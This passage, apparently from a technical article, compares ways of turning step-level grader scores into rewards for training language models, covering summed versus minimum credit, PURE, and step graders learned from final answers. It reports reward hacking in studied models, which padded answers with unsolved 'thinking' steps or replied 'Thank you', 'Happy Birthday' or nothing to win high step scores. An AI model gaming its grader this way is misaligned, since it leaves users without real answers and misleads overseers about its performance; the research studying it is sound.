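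The last step is good but gets zero, which is less than the bad step before it gets. This makes more sense with the paper's grader, which gives wrong steps negative scores. If the four scores become 0.8, 0.6, −0.6 and 0.8, the minimum returns are −0.6 for the first three steps and 0 for the last. The sum return for the bad step is still +0.2, because a good step follows it.

Cheng and colleagues show how summing step rewards led the model to exploit them. In one wrong solution from training, three opening steps of general thinking scored well, and some of the six solution steps that followed contained errors. Summing gave the thinking steps advantages of +2.54, +1.57 and +0.82, and gave all six solution steps negative advantages. The model learned to think about the problem without solving it. Using the minimum instead gave every step of the same response a negative advantage.

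With sums, training collapsed at step 25, and by step 80 the average on five mathematics benchmarks was around 30, compared with 39.5 for the untrained Qwen2.5-Math-7B. With the minimum, training stayed stable for more than 200 steps and took about 30% as many steps as with final-answer checks to reach the same accuracy on one benchmark. The paper reports an average of 49.3 for this version, but its five published scores average 48.3, the same as with final-answer checks alone. Adding these checks for a tenth of the problems raised the average to 53.3. Almost all of that gain came from AMC23, where accuracy rose from 60.0% to 82.5%.

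The minimum delayed exploitation but didn't prevent it. Around training step 270, the model trained only on step scores began to answer "Thank you" or "Happy Birthday", or to write nothing. The grader reads each step without knowing whether more will follow, so it scored these openings highly. Taking a minimum over steps carries this risk because a response with no bad steps has a high minimum even if it leaves out everything important. Omitting any mention of urgent care, for example, doesn't lower the score of the sentences that are there, so the designer would also need a check on the finished response.

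A failing response can still be reinforced under minimum credit if its worst step is less bad than the worst steps of the other responses. The steps after an error can also be reinforced slightly, since their return of zero is above the average when most returns are negative.

PURE approximates the minimum by multiplying each score by a softmax weight with a temperature of 0.1, so the total is the softmax-weighted mean with $\beta=10$. For the four scores in the table, this gives 0.203, while the exact minimum is 0.2. But PURE also has the softmax-weighted mean's flaw that raising a good score can lower the total.

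### Learning which step was at fault

Cheng and colleagues trained their grader on steps that people had labeled, which is expensive. Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *The Weakest Link Tells It All*, train a step grader from final answers alone. It estimates the probability $p_t$ that a solution contains an error by step $t$, and the method pools these estimates into one prediction for the whole solution:

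$$\hat p=\sum_t w_t\,p_t,\qquad w_t=\frac{e^{p_t/\alpha}}{\sum_j e^{p_j/\alpha}}.$$

Training adjusts the grader so that $\hat p$ predicts whether the final answer is wrong. A solution is only as sound as its worst step, so Jia and colleagues tried setting $\hat p$ to the largest $p_t$. The grader soon made meaningful predictions only at the last step, where it has the whole solution and can predict the outcome without locating the error.

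The softmax weights give every step some influence, so a high temperature $\alpha$ spreads the blame over harmless steps, while a very low one puts nearly all of it on a single step. In terms of correctness scores $1-p_t$, this is again the softmax-weighted mean. However, Jia and colleagues hold the weights constant when calculating gradients, so raising any $p_t$ raises $\hat p$, and the reversal that affects PURE does not occur in training.

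They report that the grader beats others trained only on final answers at finding errors and at choosing the best of several solutions. Their proof that it can learn correct step labels requires, roughly, that no harmless step appear almost exclusively in failed solutions. In the fever example, if harmless sentences are equally common in passing and failing responses and 10% of responses pass the urgent-care check, 90% of those sentences' appearances are in failures. If no response passes, the condition fails, and the grader cannot distinguish harmless sentences from the cause of the failure. Omissions are also difficult, because an answer that hasn't mentioned urgent care is not wrong until it ends.

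This method produces a grader, so whether a failing response gets reinforced depends on how training uses its scores. Summing them would bring back the padding problem.

### A recursion for minimum returns

A learner with a critic needs a way to calculate the minimum one step at a time. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Recursive Reward Aggregation*, show that many rules besides the sum allow this. For the minimum, the return is

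$$G_t=\min(r_t,\;\gamma\,G_{t+1}),$$

starting from infinity after the last step. Working backwards through 0.9, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.9 without discounting gives 0.9 for the last step and 0.2 for the other three. The last step thus keeps its own score, whereas PURE gives it zero. A good sentence after a critical error can therefore be reinforced, but good sentences before the error cannot raise their return above the error's score.

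Discounting distorts the minimum because it shrinks later scores. At $\gamma=0.99$, a score of 0.9 counts for less than 0.2 after about 150 steps, so a long, good response can look worse than a short one with a serious error. Tang and colleagues used an undiscounted minimum in their simulated moon-landing task, where it led to a cautious descent and fewer crashes, but they did not test it on language models.

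A critic can also overestimate the expected minimum when rewards are random. Suppose the current step scores 0.5 and the next will score 0 or 1 with equal probability. The expected minimum is 0.25, but a critic that takes the minimum of 0.5 and the next step's average score gets 0.5. Tang and colleagues avoid this error by tracking the whole distribution of future returns, but leave a full study of the random case to later work.

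The best choice can also depend on earlier scores, so *Tackling Decision Processes with Non-Cumulative Objectives using Reinforcement Learning* (2024) adds information about past rewards to the state. For example, a model might choose between a sentence that will score 0.4 and one that is equally likely to score 0.1 or 0.9. If all earlier sentences scored 1, the second option has the higher expected minimum, 0.5 against 0.4. If one of them scored 0.3, the first option has the higher expected minimum, 0.3 against 0.2. A language model's state includes the earlier text but not the grader's scores, so a critic would have to infer the lowest score so far or receive it as an input.
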